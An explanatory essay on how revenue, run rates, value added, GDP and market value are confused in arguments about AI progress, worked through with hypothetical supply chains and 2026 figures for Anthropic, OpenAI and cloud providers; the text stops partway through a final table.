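# Measurement errors in economic arguments about AI progress

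## What do revenue, value added, GDP and market value measure?

People who argue about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing often cite what AI companies earn, what their shares are worth, what they spend on data centers, or how quickly the economy around them grows. These figures measure different things, but people often compare or add them as if they measured the same thing. The Irish Times' *AI bubble?* (2026), an October article about the chip designer Nvidia, has a headline that continues "Nvidia is now bigger than Japan". Most readers will take "Japan" to mean Japan's gross domestic product (GDP), which is roughly the value of what the country produces in a year and is somewhat more than $4 trillion. Nvidia's market value, its share price times its number of shares, was about $5.8 trillion at the time, according to Maariv's *חברה אחת, שווי של מדינה* ("One company, the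 value of a country").

The comparison fails because its result depends on the words "in a year". Nvidia's market value was an amount on a particular day, while Japan's output accumulates over time, at about $4 trillion per year, $1 trillion per quarter or $40 trillion per decade. Nvidia looks more than five times as big as Japan over a quarter but about a seventh as big over a decade, and the two figures give no reason to choose a year. Dividing Nvidia's market value by Japan's annual output gives a length of time, about a year and a third of Japanese output.

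### Stocks and flows

Economists call a quantity measured at a moment a stock and a quantity measured over a period a flow. Market value, household wealth and the number of AI chips installed in the world's data centers are stocks. Revenue, investment and GDP are flows. "Stock" in this sense does not mean company shares, though the market value of a company's shares is a stock. Flows change stocks. For example, a cloud company's spending on chips this year adds to the chips it has installed, and scrapping chips reduces them.

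Revenue is a flow, so a revenue figure needs a stated period. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, by the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), draws on the registration document that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed before it sold shares to the public. It reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from a few hundred million dollars to $12 billion in 18 months. The $12 billion appears to be revenue for a single quarter, the second of 2026, so reading it as annual revenue would understate the pace of sales by a factor of four. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The lower figure equals 125 quarters of revenue at that pace, or about 31 years, so investors who buy at that price are counting on revenue to grow a good deal.

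### A supply chain from electricity to legal advice

Revenue is what a firm earns from sales in a period, before subtracting any costs. The firm spends some of it on intermediate inputs, which are goods and services that it buys from other firms and uses up in making something else. A producer's value added is the value of its output minus the value of its intermediate inputs, and GDP is the total value added produced within a country in a period.

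A hypothetical economy shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose that in one year a power company, which for simplicity buys nothing from anyone, sells $10 billion of electricity to a cloud firm. The cloud firm sells $50 billion of computing to an AI lab, the lab sells $80 billion of access to its model to an app maker, and the app maker sells $100 billion of software to a law firm. The law firm sells $300 billion of legal services to the public.

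| Producer | Sells | Buys from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cloud firm | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| AI lab | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| App maker | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Law firm | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 540 | 240 | 300 |

The three AI firms (cloud, lab, app maker) have revenues of 50, 80 and 100, which sum to 230. Their value added is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90. GDP is 300, so the AI firms produce 30% of it, but a commentator who divides their total revenue by GDP gets 77%. The 77% is not a share of anything, since the same calculation for every firm in the table gives "shares" that add up to 180%.

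There are two ways to reach the 300, and they must agree. One is to count only final sales, meaning sales to someone who will not use the purchase up in making something else to sell. The public's 300 of legal services is the only final sale in this economy. The other is to add up value added, producer by producer:

(10 − 0) + (50 − 10) + (80 − 50) + (100 − 80) + (300 − 100) = 300

Each sale between firms appears twice in that line, added as the seller's revenue and subtracted as the buyer's cost, so these sales cancel and only the last sale is left. This works for any number of firms in the chain. The AI firms together add 90 for the same reason, since they sell software outside the group for 100 and buy only 10 of electricity from outside it.

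Value added is what a firm has left to pay its workers and owners and to cover taxes and wear on its equipment, so it is not the same as profit. If the lab, with value added of 30, pays its staff 45, it makes an operating loss of 15 but still contributes 30 to GDP, because its staff earn 45 and its owners lose 15. Statisticians can therefore calculate GDP in a third way, by adding up incomes.

A few years earlier, the law firm had no software and did everything with its own staff. It sold 300 of legal services and bought nothing, so its value added was 300. GDP was also 300, the same as it is now. Between the two dates AI revenue rose from zero to 230 but GDP did not change, because the purchases only shifted 100 of value added from the law firm to its suppliers. Whether the country gained depends on things the table doesn't show, such as whether the lawyers the firm no longer needs found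 other work, and whether the public got more or better legal services for its 300.

### How national accounts record an AI purchase

National accounts are the books in which a statistical agency records a country's output, spending and income. On the spending side they follow an identity:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. What a purchase does to GDP depends on who buys and for what use, and much less on the product. Three economists at the Bank of Italy, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, worked through the American case with hypothetical purchases like these:

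| Purchase | Entry in the US accounts | Direct addition to GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| A person buys a ChatGPT subscription | Consumption | Yes |
| OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud | Investment, as research and development (R&D) | Yes |
| The Department of Defense runs its models on Microsoft's cloud | Government consumption | Yes |
| A foreign firm uses Google's cloud in a US data center | Export | Yes |
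| A company buys ChatGPT for general use by its staff | Intermediate input | No |

The last row describes every AI sale in the invented economy. All 230 of AI revenue came from firms that used up what they bought, so it reached GDP only as part of the price of legal services. GDP also depends on how each buyer uses its purchase. Suppose the lab uses its 50 of computing to train next year's model while still selling 80 of access to its existing model. National accountants treat the training as producing a long-lived asset, so they add investment of 50 to consumption of 300, and GDP is 350. Adding up value added gives the same total, because the lab's output is now 130 (the 80 it sells and the 50 it keeps), and subtracting 50 of computing leaves 80 instead of the earlier 30. GDP rises by 50 even though every invoice is the same as before. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, this treatment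 applies only if the company's own accounts record the computing as R&D.

Suppose instead that the law firm is abroad and the lab again uses its computing to serve customers. The app maker's 100 of software is now an export, and GDP at home is 10 + 40 + 30 + 20 = 100. The foreign country's GDP is 200, which is its 300 of legal services minus 100 of imported software. GDP subtracts imports (M) because spending on legal services already includes the imported software. Location matters because GDP counts only what is produced within a country, so the export in the table has Google's cloud running in a US data center.

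How GDP records spending on AI can depend on the details of a contract. The website New Space Economy, in a summary of three working papers from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP, describes a software company that pays for an AI code generator and then sells custom software to a client. The code generator may count as an intermediate input if the license covers a short period, while a longer license can count as capital expenditure, meaning spending on a long-lived asset. Two companies could therefore use the same tool in the same way and affect GDP differently. A telecommunications company makes an investment whether it hires a contractor to build an AI customer-service application or has its own engineers build one, although the second case involves no sale.

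The US accounts have no direct line item for AI, according to BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*. AI software falls under software, AI chips under semiconductors, and model training under R&D. GDP therefore already includes AI activity that fits an existing category, but the statistics don't separate it from the other activity in that category.

Data on the split between final and intermediate use are also missing, as far as Carpinelli and colleagues know. They assume that final users currently buy a large share of AI services, because firms outside the AI industry have only begun to adopt them. This assumption lets them expect AI revenue to appear quickly in GDP, but it seems doubtful given their own description of the industry. They write that AI labs earn money mainly from programmatic access, which corporations typically buy to build software or automate their work, and from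 subscriptions, which companies and consumers buy. Some of the corporate purchases will end up as investment in software, but many would be intermediate inputs, like the law firm's, and their number should grow as more ordinary firms adopt AI.

### Prices, hours and productivity

All the amounts so far are nominal, measured in the prices of the year in question. Real amounts remove the effect of price changes. Suppose the law firm's 300 came from 100 contracts at 3 each, and the next year it draws up 150 contracts at 2 each. Nominal GDP is still 300. At the first year's prices, the 150 contracts are worth 450, so real GDP has grown by half.

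To separate price changes from output growth across a whole economy, statisticians need a price index, or deflator, for each kind of product, and the index has to account for changes in quality. If this year's contract is twice as thorough as last year's and sells for the same price, its price has fallen after adjusting for quality. Prices for AI services are hard to measure this way because the services improve quickly, and sellers bundle them with other software or offer them cheaply to attract users. New Space Economy therefore warns that analysts without good deflators may mistake price changes for output growth, or the reverse. GDP may also leave out some of what AI produces.

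Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If everyone in the invented economy together worked 30 units of time in both years, labour productivity rose from 10 to 15. The rise by itself gives no clue to the cause. The law firm may have better software, or it may simply have bought more computers for each lawyer. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to separate these. It is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for, and in growth rates economists usually calculate it as

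TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

Suppose a country's output and capital both grow by 5% and its hours worked by 1%, and capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%. TFP growth is 5 − (0.4 × 5) − (0.6 × 1) = 2.4%. Labour productivity grows by about 4%, of which 2.4 points come from TFP and 1.6 from workers having more capital each. Because TFP is a leftover, it also includes everything that statisticians fail to measure. An AI tool that raises output without being counted as capital would raise measured TFP, and so would an overestimate of output.

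Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, whose working paper BEA summarises, sorted industries by how many of their businesses reported using AI and put the top quarter in a high-use group. They then compared how productivity growth changed after 2021 in that group and in the other industries. By New Space Economy's account, TFP growth was about 2 percentage points a year higher in the high-use group, and labour productivity growth was about 1 point higher, with weaker statistical support. The difference in labour productivity was smaller because an industry's output per hour also depends on what it buys from other industries, and the high-use group drew less on bought-in services.

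Two points a year would be an enormous effect for a technology this new, which is a reason for caution. The model cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that happened to those industries after 2021. The productivity result also depends on which year's AI use determines the heavy users. When Highfill and Samuels sorted industries by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the result weakened, though there was still a sign that AI saves labour. They call the findings preliminary.

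### Four meanings of "AI progress"

"AI progress" can mean at least four things in these arguments, and people switch between them without noticing. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well. Diffusion is how widely and intensively people and firms use that capability. The effect on output is how much that use changes the quantity or quality of what the economy produces. Expected profit is what investors think the owners of AI companies will eventually earn. Each economic figure is evidence about only some of these.

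| Figure | Capability | Diffusion | Effect on output | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Indirectly | Yes, for paid use | No | In part |
| Capital expenditure | No | No | Only as spending | Yes, the spender's expectation |
| GDP | No | No | Yes, mixed with all other causes | No |
| Productivity | No | No | Yes, mixed with all other causes | No |
| Market value | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | Yes |

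Revenue, value added, GDP and market value barely measure what an AI system can do, which has to be tested directly. A model that its developer keeps for internal use adds to capability as soon as it finishes training but brings in no revenue. Its training enters GDP as investment, but valued at cost rather than by what the model can do, so a failed training run and a highly successful one that cost the same add the same amount to that year's GDP.

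Of these measures, revenue comes closest to diffusion, since customers seldom keep paying for something they do not use. But revenue is price times quantity, so it can fall because the price falls. If a rival lab matches the model in the original supply chain and the price of access halves, with nothing else changing, the app maker pays 40 instead of 80. AI revenue drops from 230 to 190. The lab's value added goes from 30 to −10 and the app maker's from 20 to 60, so the AI firms together still add 90, and GDP is still 300. The lab's revenue halves, which would look like a collapse, even though the app maker has the same capability as before and the law firm uses just as much software. Revenue also leaves out free use. Surveys measure diffusion more directly by asking firms whether they use AI, but they count a firm where one employee uses it the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business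 around it.

Investors' expectations can change within hours. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, its market value fell from $2.01 trillion just before noon to roughly $1.75 trillion by the close. It would be strange to conclude from this $260 billion drop that AI progress had reversed. Expected profit also depends on how a market divides its gains. If investors decide that Anthropic will take customers from a competitor, its market value rises and the competitor's falls, though the economy may produce no more than it otherwise would have. If they decide that competition will push prices down to cost, both values can fall while use of the models spreads faster.

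## What does an AI company's reported revenue count?

At the end of September 2026, four different figures for Anthropic's annual revenue were correct. Revenue was $4.6 billion for 2025, the last full year, and about $35 billion for the twelve months that had just ended. The latest quarter's revenue times four was $68 billion, and the run rate was about $71 billion. The first three figures come from numbers in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the registration document, and Ehsan (2026) calculates the fourth in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. The figures differ so much because revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year and each figure covers a different period.

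### Recognised revenue and run rate

Recognised revenue is what a company records for a completed period under accounting rules, such as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) in the US. A company recognises revenue as it delivers the service, so a customer who pays $240 in January for a year's subscription adds $20 to revenue each month. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Journalists and investors also call it annualised revenue or annual recurring revenue (ARR), although the revenue may not recur.

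Anthropic's formula has two parts, which Ehsan takes from an amended version of the filing. The company multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. On 31 October 2026 the result was about $81 billion. Usage fees made up 79% of revenue over the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. If the same split held in October, Anthropic had taken in about $4.92 billion of usage fees in 28 days and $1.42 billion of subscriptions in a month:

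(4.92 × 13) + (1.42 × 12) ≈ 81

Each extra $100 million of usage in the 28-day window therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The account is second-hand, but an accident of that size within one window would temporarily add $6.5 billion to the run rate.

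Anthropic cautions that its $81 billion run rate is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast, and that no outside party has verified it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate can also include revenue from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. Sacra reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, these customers accounted for 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months.

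OpenAI's method is similar, though the descriptions are second-hand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which cites the technology publication The Information, OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites the Wall Street Journal and describes the figure as active subscriptions plus a yearly projection from recent usage. By that account, OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so outsiders have much less to check its run rate against. In October, AI stocks fell on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized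 revenue is much lower*).

### How growth separates the two measures

Suppose a firm's sales run at a pace of r dollars a year on 1 January and grow at a constant percentage rate, so that by 31 December the pace is G times as high. After a fraction t of the year the pace is r × Gᵗ. Revenue for the year is the area under that curve:

revenue for the year = ∫₀¹ r Gᵗ dt = r (G − 1) / ln G

The pace on 31 December is r × G, so

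year-end run rate ÷ revenue for the year = G ln G / (G − 1)

For a firm that grows tenfold, the ratio is 10 × 2.303 / 9, or about 2.6. A firm that starts the year at a pace of $1 billion and ends it at $10 billion has sold only $3.9 billion along the way. The ratio is about 1.4 for a firm that doubles and 1.05 for one that grows by 10%, which is why most industries can treat the two measures as nearly the same thing. (A formula like Anthropic's gives a slightly lower ratio, about 2.3 for tenfold growth, because it averages over the last four weeks instead of using the last day's pace.)

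In 2025 Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion, and its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion. The year-end run rate was therefore about 2.0 times the year's revenue. If the run rate is calculated from the latest four weeks of revenue, growth at a constant percentage rate would have given a ratio of about 2.3. The lower actual ratio suggests that percentage growth was fastest early in the year.

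The 2026 quarters allow a closer test. The fourth column of the table below gives the run rate that Anthropic's formula would produce on each quarter's last day if revenue had grown steadily at the rate between the previous quarter and that one. The recognised revenue comes from Anthropic's filing, via Sacra. The reported run rates come from Anthropic's April announcement, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Bloomberg's figure for July, as relayed in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, and Ehsan's calculation for September.

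| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Revenue × 4 | Run rate at quarter's end under steady growth | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 18.9 | 25 | Over 30 (6 April) |
| Second | 11.6 | 46.2 | 61 | Over 65 (31 July) |
| Third | 17.0 | 67.8 | 77 | About 71 (30 September) |

In the first quarter, the reported figure was higher than steady growth would give, so growth was speeding up. The July run rate of $65 billion was a sign that growth had slowed, though it looked high next to second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion. It came a month after the quarter ended, and at the second quarter's growth rate the run rate would have passed $80 billion by then.

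The third-quarter figures can mislead in the opposite direction. Revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, but the run rate rose by at most 9% between the end of July and the end of September. Most of the 47% came from growth that had already happened by July, because the second quarter's total includes April, when the run rate was only a little over $30 billion. In October alone, the run rate rose by 14%.

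A run rate far above recognised revenue shows that a firm has been growing, but not that it still is. It also doesn't measure a year's sales. Even if Anthropic's run rate stays at $81 billion through December, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion.

### Gross and net reporting of sales through cloud partners

Run rates and recognised revenue also both depend on whether a lab treats a sale through a cloud provider as its own or the provider's. Both labs sell some of their services through cloud providers, who bill the customer, keep a cut and pass on the rest. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A lab that reports gross revenue counts everything the customer paid and records the provider's cut as a cost, while a lab that reports net revenue counts only its own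 share.

Anthropic reports gross revenue. According to The Decoder in March 2026, OpenAI reports some revenue gross and some net. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reports the total before that deduction, which is gross. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, OpenAI records only the 20% it receives, which is net.

*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* ("Anthropic's $2 trillion IPO exposes its own weak spot"), by 龙, cites a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained. It reports that Anthropic made $2.16 billion of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google and paid them a cut of about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. The table shows what happens to $100 from a customer at these rates.

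| | Anthropic, as it reports | Anthropic, if it reported net | OpenAI, sale on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lab's revenue | 100 | 84 | 20 |
| Partner's cut, as a cost | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for the lab | 84 | 84 | 20 |

The choice between gross and net changes Anthropic's revenue but leaves its profit, and its value added, the same.

Under accounting rules, a company reports the full value of a sale if it is the principal and only its share if it is an agent. Accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that the distinction depends on who controls the client relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and provides the service. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal on Azure. In McKenna's view, neither is necessarily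 wrong, and two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in a memo to staff that Anthropic's run rate, $30 billion according to Gizmodo, was about $8 billion too high because it included the share of sales that cloud partners keep. The $8 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the draft prospectus. If 47% of the $30 billion went through cloud partners, as in 2025, they would have to keep 57 cents of each dollar to take $8 billion. They kept about 16 cents in 2025, and at that rate they would take a little over $2 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the partners' share was 6–10% of revenue. The 2025 share was within that range, at $351 million of $4.585 billion, or 7.7%.

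If net reporting cut Anthropic's October run rate by 6–10%, from $81 billion to between $73 billion and $76 billion, accounting would explain between a sixth and a quarter of the gap with OpenAI's $50 billion.

This conversion puts Anthropic's revenue on a net basis but leaves OpenAI's figures unchanged. Putting both labs on a gross basis could matter more, because each dollar that OpenAI books from Azure represents five dollars of sales. If the terms from March still hold, closing the $31 billion gap this way would require OpenAI to book nearly $8 billion a year from Azure, on about $39 billion of sales there. That seems like a lot for one sales channel, but we can't rule it out from the headline run rate alone.

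### Circular deals

Amazon and Google, which resell Claude, also own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found the same companies among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its customer, and the customer spends some of the money on the supplier's products. Critics worry that the supplier's revenue from such deals is partly its own money coming back.

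Suppose a cloud firm invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $10 billion on that firm's computing. The cloud firm reports $10 billion of revenue, but it has received its own money back and has in effect traded computing for shares. If the lab goes on to sell $15 billion of services to outside customers, their payments would have covered the computing bill without the investment, and the cloud firm's revenue reflects outside demand. If the lab sells only $2 billion, investors paid at least $8 billion of the bill. The cloud firm's revenue then depends on investors, including itself, continuing to fund the lab.

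In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, as Zinner calculates from the prospectus, so at least half of that bill had to come from money it had raised. Over the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. By then customers were paying for the computing, even though the investors and the suppliers were still the same companies.

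A supplier's investment can also be much smaller than the spending it expects in return. EconoTimes reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, with up to $15 billion more available under a financing agreement. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud, AWS, by April 2036. Amazon's full $33 billion would cover at most 30% of that, and the rest has to come from customers or other investors. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, so Amazon could keep reporting this revenue for some time after demand for Claude had fallen.

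An AI company's total spending on computing limits how much of a cloud provider's existing revenue can come from it. AWS had revenue of about $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Ehsan notes that Amazon doesn't disclose how much came from Anthropic. But Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure across all its suppliers that quarter, so its share of AWS revenue can hardly have been much more than a fifth.

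Anthropic's own revenue would be circular only if its investors were also the users of Claude. PitchBook (2026), the financial data company, describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its "largest revenue counterparties", but much of the money that passes through them comes from other companies that buy Claude on their clouds. If a bank buys Claude on AWS, that is outside demand even though Amazon collects the payment. Amazon's purchases for its own products are more doubtful, but they are still real purchases if Amazon would have made them without owning the shares.

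### What revenue growth shows

Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending or stop at any time. At the end of September, contracts that customers had signed but Anthropic had not yet fulfilled came to $13.8 billion, a little over two months of sales at that month's pace. Investors worry about customers' freedom to leave, but it makes the revenue better evidence of demand, since customers decide each month whether Claude is worth the price. The growth is also fairly broad. Ehsan counts more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 in a year, up from just over 950 twelve months earlier, though the five largest customers still supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

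Usage of Anthropic's models grew somewhat faster than its revenue because prices fell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

A buyer who pays a dollar for something expects it to be worth at least a dollar, so revenue is a minimum for the value customers expect, and that minimum has risen very quickly. Customers can still be wrong. Axios cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. This is weaker evidence of overspending than it seems, since a company may buy AI to produce more instead of to cut costs, and a saving of 8% can be worth having. But some of 2026's revenue surely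 comes from experiments that companies will later regret, and a year or two of renewals will be better evidence of value than first purchases.

In March 2026 OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion. By the summer Anthropic led by $65 billion to $40 billion, though the relative ability of their models probably did not change nearly as much. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's models were in a weak period relative to its rivals' in the third quarter, when its revenue still grew by about 45%. Model quality does affect sales. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic would have grown faster with better models, and Landymore reports that insiders blame OpenAI's flat autumn on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Customers often use both companies' models and move work between them after each release, so a change in revenue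 is some evidence, though delayed and very noisy, of which models customers currently prefer for the work they pay for.

A lab's revenue depends mostly on who its customers are. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay little or nothing, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay by usage and can spend very large amounts. Google puts its Gemini models into Search and its office software, so much of the money they bring in is not reported as AI revenue. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can run them. When an American company uses Moonshot's Kimi K3 through a US hosting firm such as Fireworks, it pays Fireworks, so heavy use of the model may add little to Moonshot's revenue.

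## Can AI revenue be compared with a country's GDP?

No AI lab's revenue is yet large compared with a major economy's GDP, but projected revenue for the whole industry is. *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (Jassem, 2026), a graphic from late September 2026 for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, compares the revenue that AI companies will need by 2031 with the GDP of the world's largest economies, and only those of the US and China are larger.

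Revenue, unlike GDP, includes the value of whatever a firm bought from other firms, so comparing the two could easily mislead a reader into thinking that AI companies will soon produce more than Germany or Japan. A wholesaler that buys goods for $95 billion and sells them for $100 billion has revenue larger than a $90 billion GDP, though it has added at most $5 billion of value. The national equivalent of revenue is gross output, which is the sales of all the country's producers plus what they make for their own use. American gross output is about three-quarters larger than GDP. In the invented supply chain from electricity to legal services, gross output was 540 and GDP was 300.

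### Where the $6 trillion comes from

The figure comes from the consultancy Bain, whose chapter on the subject is Quinn (2026), *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, explains the calculation. Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031. It assumes that capital spending is about 25% of the industry's revenue, as it tends to be for cloud providers. Revenue then has to be

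$1.5 trillion ÷ 0.25 = $6 trillion

This is the revenue at which the expected spending would look normal for a cloud business, not a forecast of what customers will pay. The same spending would require $3.75 trillion in revenue at a spending-to-revenue ratio of 40%, and $7.5 trillion at 20%.

A year earlier, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) gave a much lower figure for 2030. It assumed about $500 billion of yearly data center spending, so the ratio of revenue to spending was the same. The required revenue tripled in a year because Bain tripled its spending estimate, and it will halve if companies cancel half of the planned data centers.

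Jassem describes the $6 trillion as what AI companies need to cover their costs, but Bain's arithmetic doesn't fully support this. Infrastructure accounts for only a quarter of the $6 trillion, and the industry could break even on less revenue if it accepted thinner margins than cloud providers have had.

Bain also looked for customers who might pay the $6 trillion. By Dina's account, existing products could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by 2031, mostly from businesses. Chatbots that carry advertising could add $100 billion to $200 billion or more, self-driving vehicles and industrial automation $400 billion, and "physical AI" such as robots and simulations $900 billion. The upper figures add up to $3.3 trillion, which leaves nearly half of the $6 trillion to come from products whose revenue Bain cannot yet estimate.

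These are payments from customers outside the industry, so the $6 trillion should not include the same dollar twice. It is less clear which companies are supposed to receive it. The 25% ratio comes from cloud providers, and IT Brief New Zealand described the 2025 figure as new cloud revenue. Cloud providers collect only part of what AI users pay. If labs and app makers passed on 60 cents of each dollar, users would have to pay $10 trillion for cloud providers to receive $6 trillion.

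Comparing AI companies' 2031 revenue with today's GDP also overstates their relative size, because it ignores GDP growth in the meantime. An economy of $4 trillion that grows by 9% a year in dollar terms passes $6 trillion in five years.

### Adding up revenues along the supply chain

Double counting is a bigger problem when people add up revenue from company reports. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked financial statement in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. Adding OpenAI's revenue to its payments to Microsoft gives nearly $30 billion of "AI revenue", although OpenAI's customers paid $13 billion.

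Overlapping revenue is harder to see when two companies report separately. In October 2026, SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business, within hours of the first detailed reports on Anthropic's draft prospectus. SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the companies increasingly two sides of the same computing bill. Adding their revenues counts some of the money from Claude's customers twice, when they pay Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays SpaceX.

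The size of the overlap depends on how companies divide up the work. Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centers, so running them involves no sale from a cloud company to a lab. If Microsoft bought OpenAI, their combined revenue would fall by the amount OpenAI now pays Microsoft, even if people used ChatGPT exactly as before.

Chips last for years, so they count as capital goods, not intermediate inputs. Suppose the cloud firm in the invented economy also buys 60 of chips from a domestic chipmaker that buys nothing from anyone. The cloud firm does not subtract this purchase from its value added, which stays at 40. The chipmaker adds 60, and GDP rises from 300 to 360. If the chips burned out within the year, they would be an intermediate input. The cloud firm's value added would then be −20, and GDP would stay at 300.

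So in a single year it is correct to count both the chips and the software that runs on older chips. Over a longer period some double counting remains. If the chips last five years, the cloud firm has to recover 12 a year through its prices, so the 60 that entered GDP as investment enters it again as part of the price of legal services. GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the yearly wear on capital such as chips, while net domestic product does. Over the five years GDP adds up to 1,560 and net domestic product to 1,500.

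### One lab's value added

To compare a lab with a country, we need the lab's value added. Companies do not report it, but apart from some taxes it equals pay plus operating profit plus depreciation (the yearly wear on equipment). Anthropic's amended filing gives most of the figures needed to estimate it for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million, both from unaudited statements.

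The calculation has to start from operating profit, not net profit. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Nearly all of the loss came from notes that investors can convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss. The increase didn't use up any goods or services, so it doesn't count toward GDP.

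The table breaks down the third quarter's $17.5 billion in total operating costs. The donation charge belongs in value added because a gift is not a purchase of inputs.

| Where the revenue went | $ billion | Part of value added? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 9.9 | No | Reported |
| Cloud partners' cut of sales | 1.3 | No | 2025 share of revenue |
| Other purchases | 1.4 | No | Assumed |
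| Pay and depreciation | 2.9 | Yes | Assumed |
| Matching of employees' donations | 2.0 | Yes | Reported |
| Operating loss | −0.6 | Yes | Reported |
| Revenue | 17.0 | | Reported (parts do not sum exactly because of rounding) |

Value added comes to about 2.9 + 2.0 − 0.6 = $4.3 billion, or a quarter of revenue. The weakest step is dividing up the spending that remains after computing, partners and donations, which also totals $4.3 billion. The table assumes that two-thirds of this spending went on pay and depreciation and one-third on things like marketing, software and outside contractors. If all of it went on pay and depreciation, value added was $5.8 billion. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which leaves out donations and stock-based pay. That margin implies about $1.1 billion of stock-based pay, so value added was at least $2.5 billion.

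The estimate also assumes that Anthropic bought all of its computing from other firms. That is nearly true for now. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its capital expenditure in the first half of the year at only $482 million, but Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips. If $3 billion of its quarterly computing bill were depreciation on its own chips instead of rent, Anthropic's value added would rise to $7.3 billion, the cloud providers' value added would fall by $3 billion, and GDP would not change.

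Revenue minus computing costs is a simple upper limit on value added, and it has varied a lot. The figures below use the first-half computing expense of $8.945 billion from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Tully's figures for single quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Computing and infrastructure ($bn) | Left over ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
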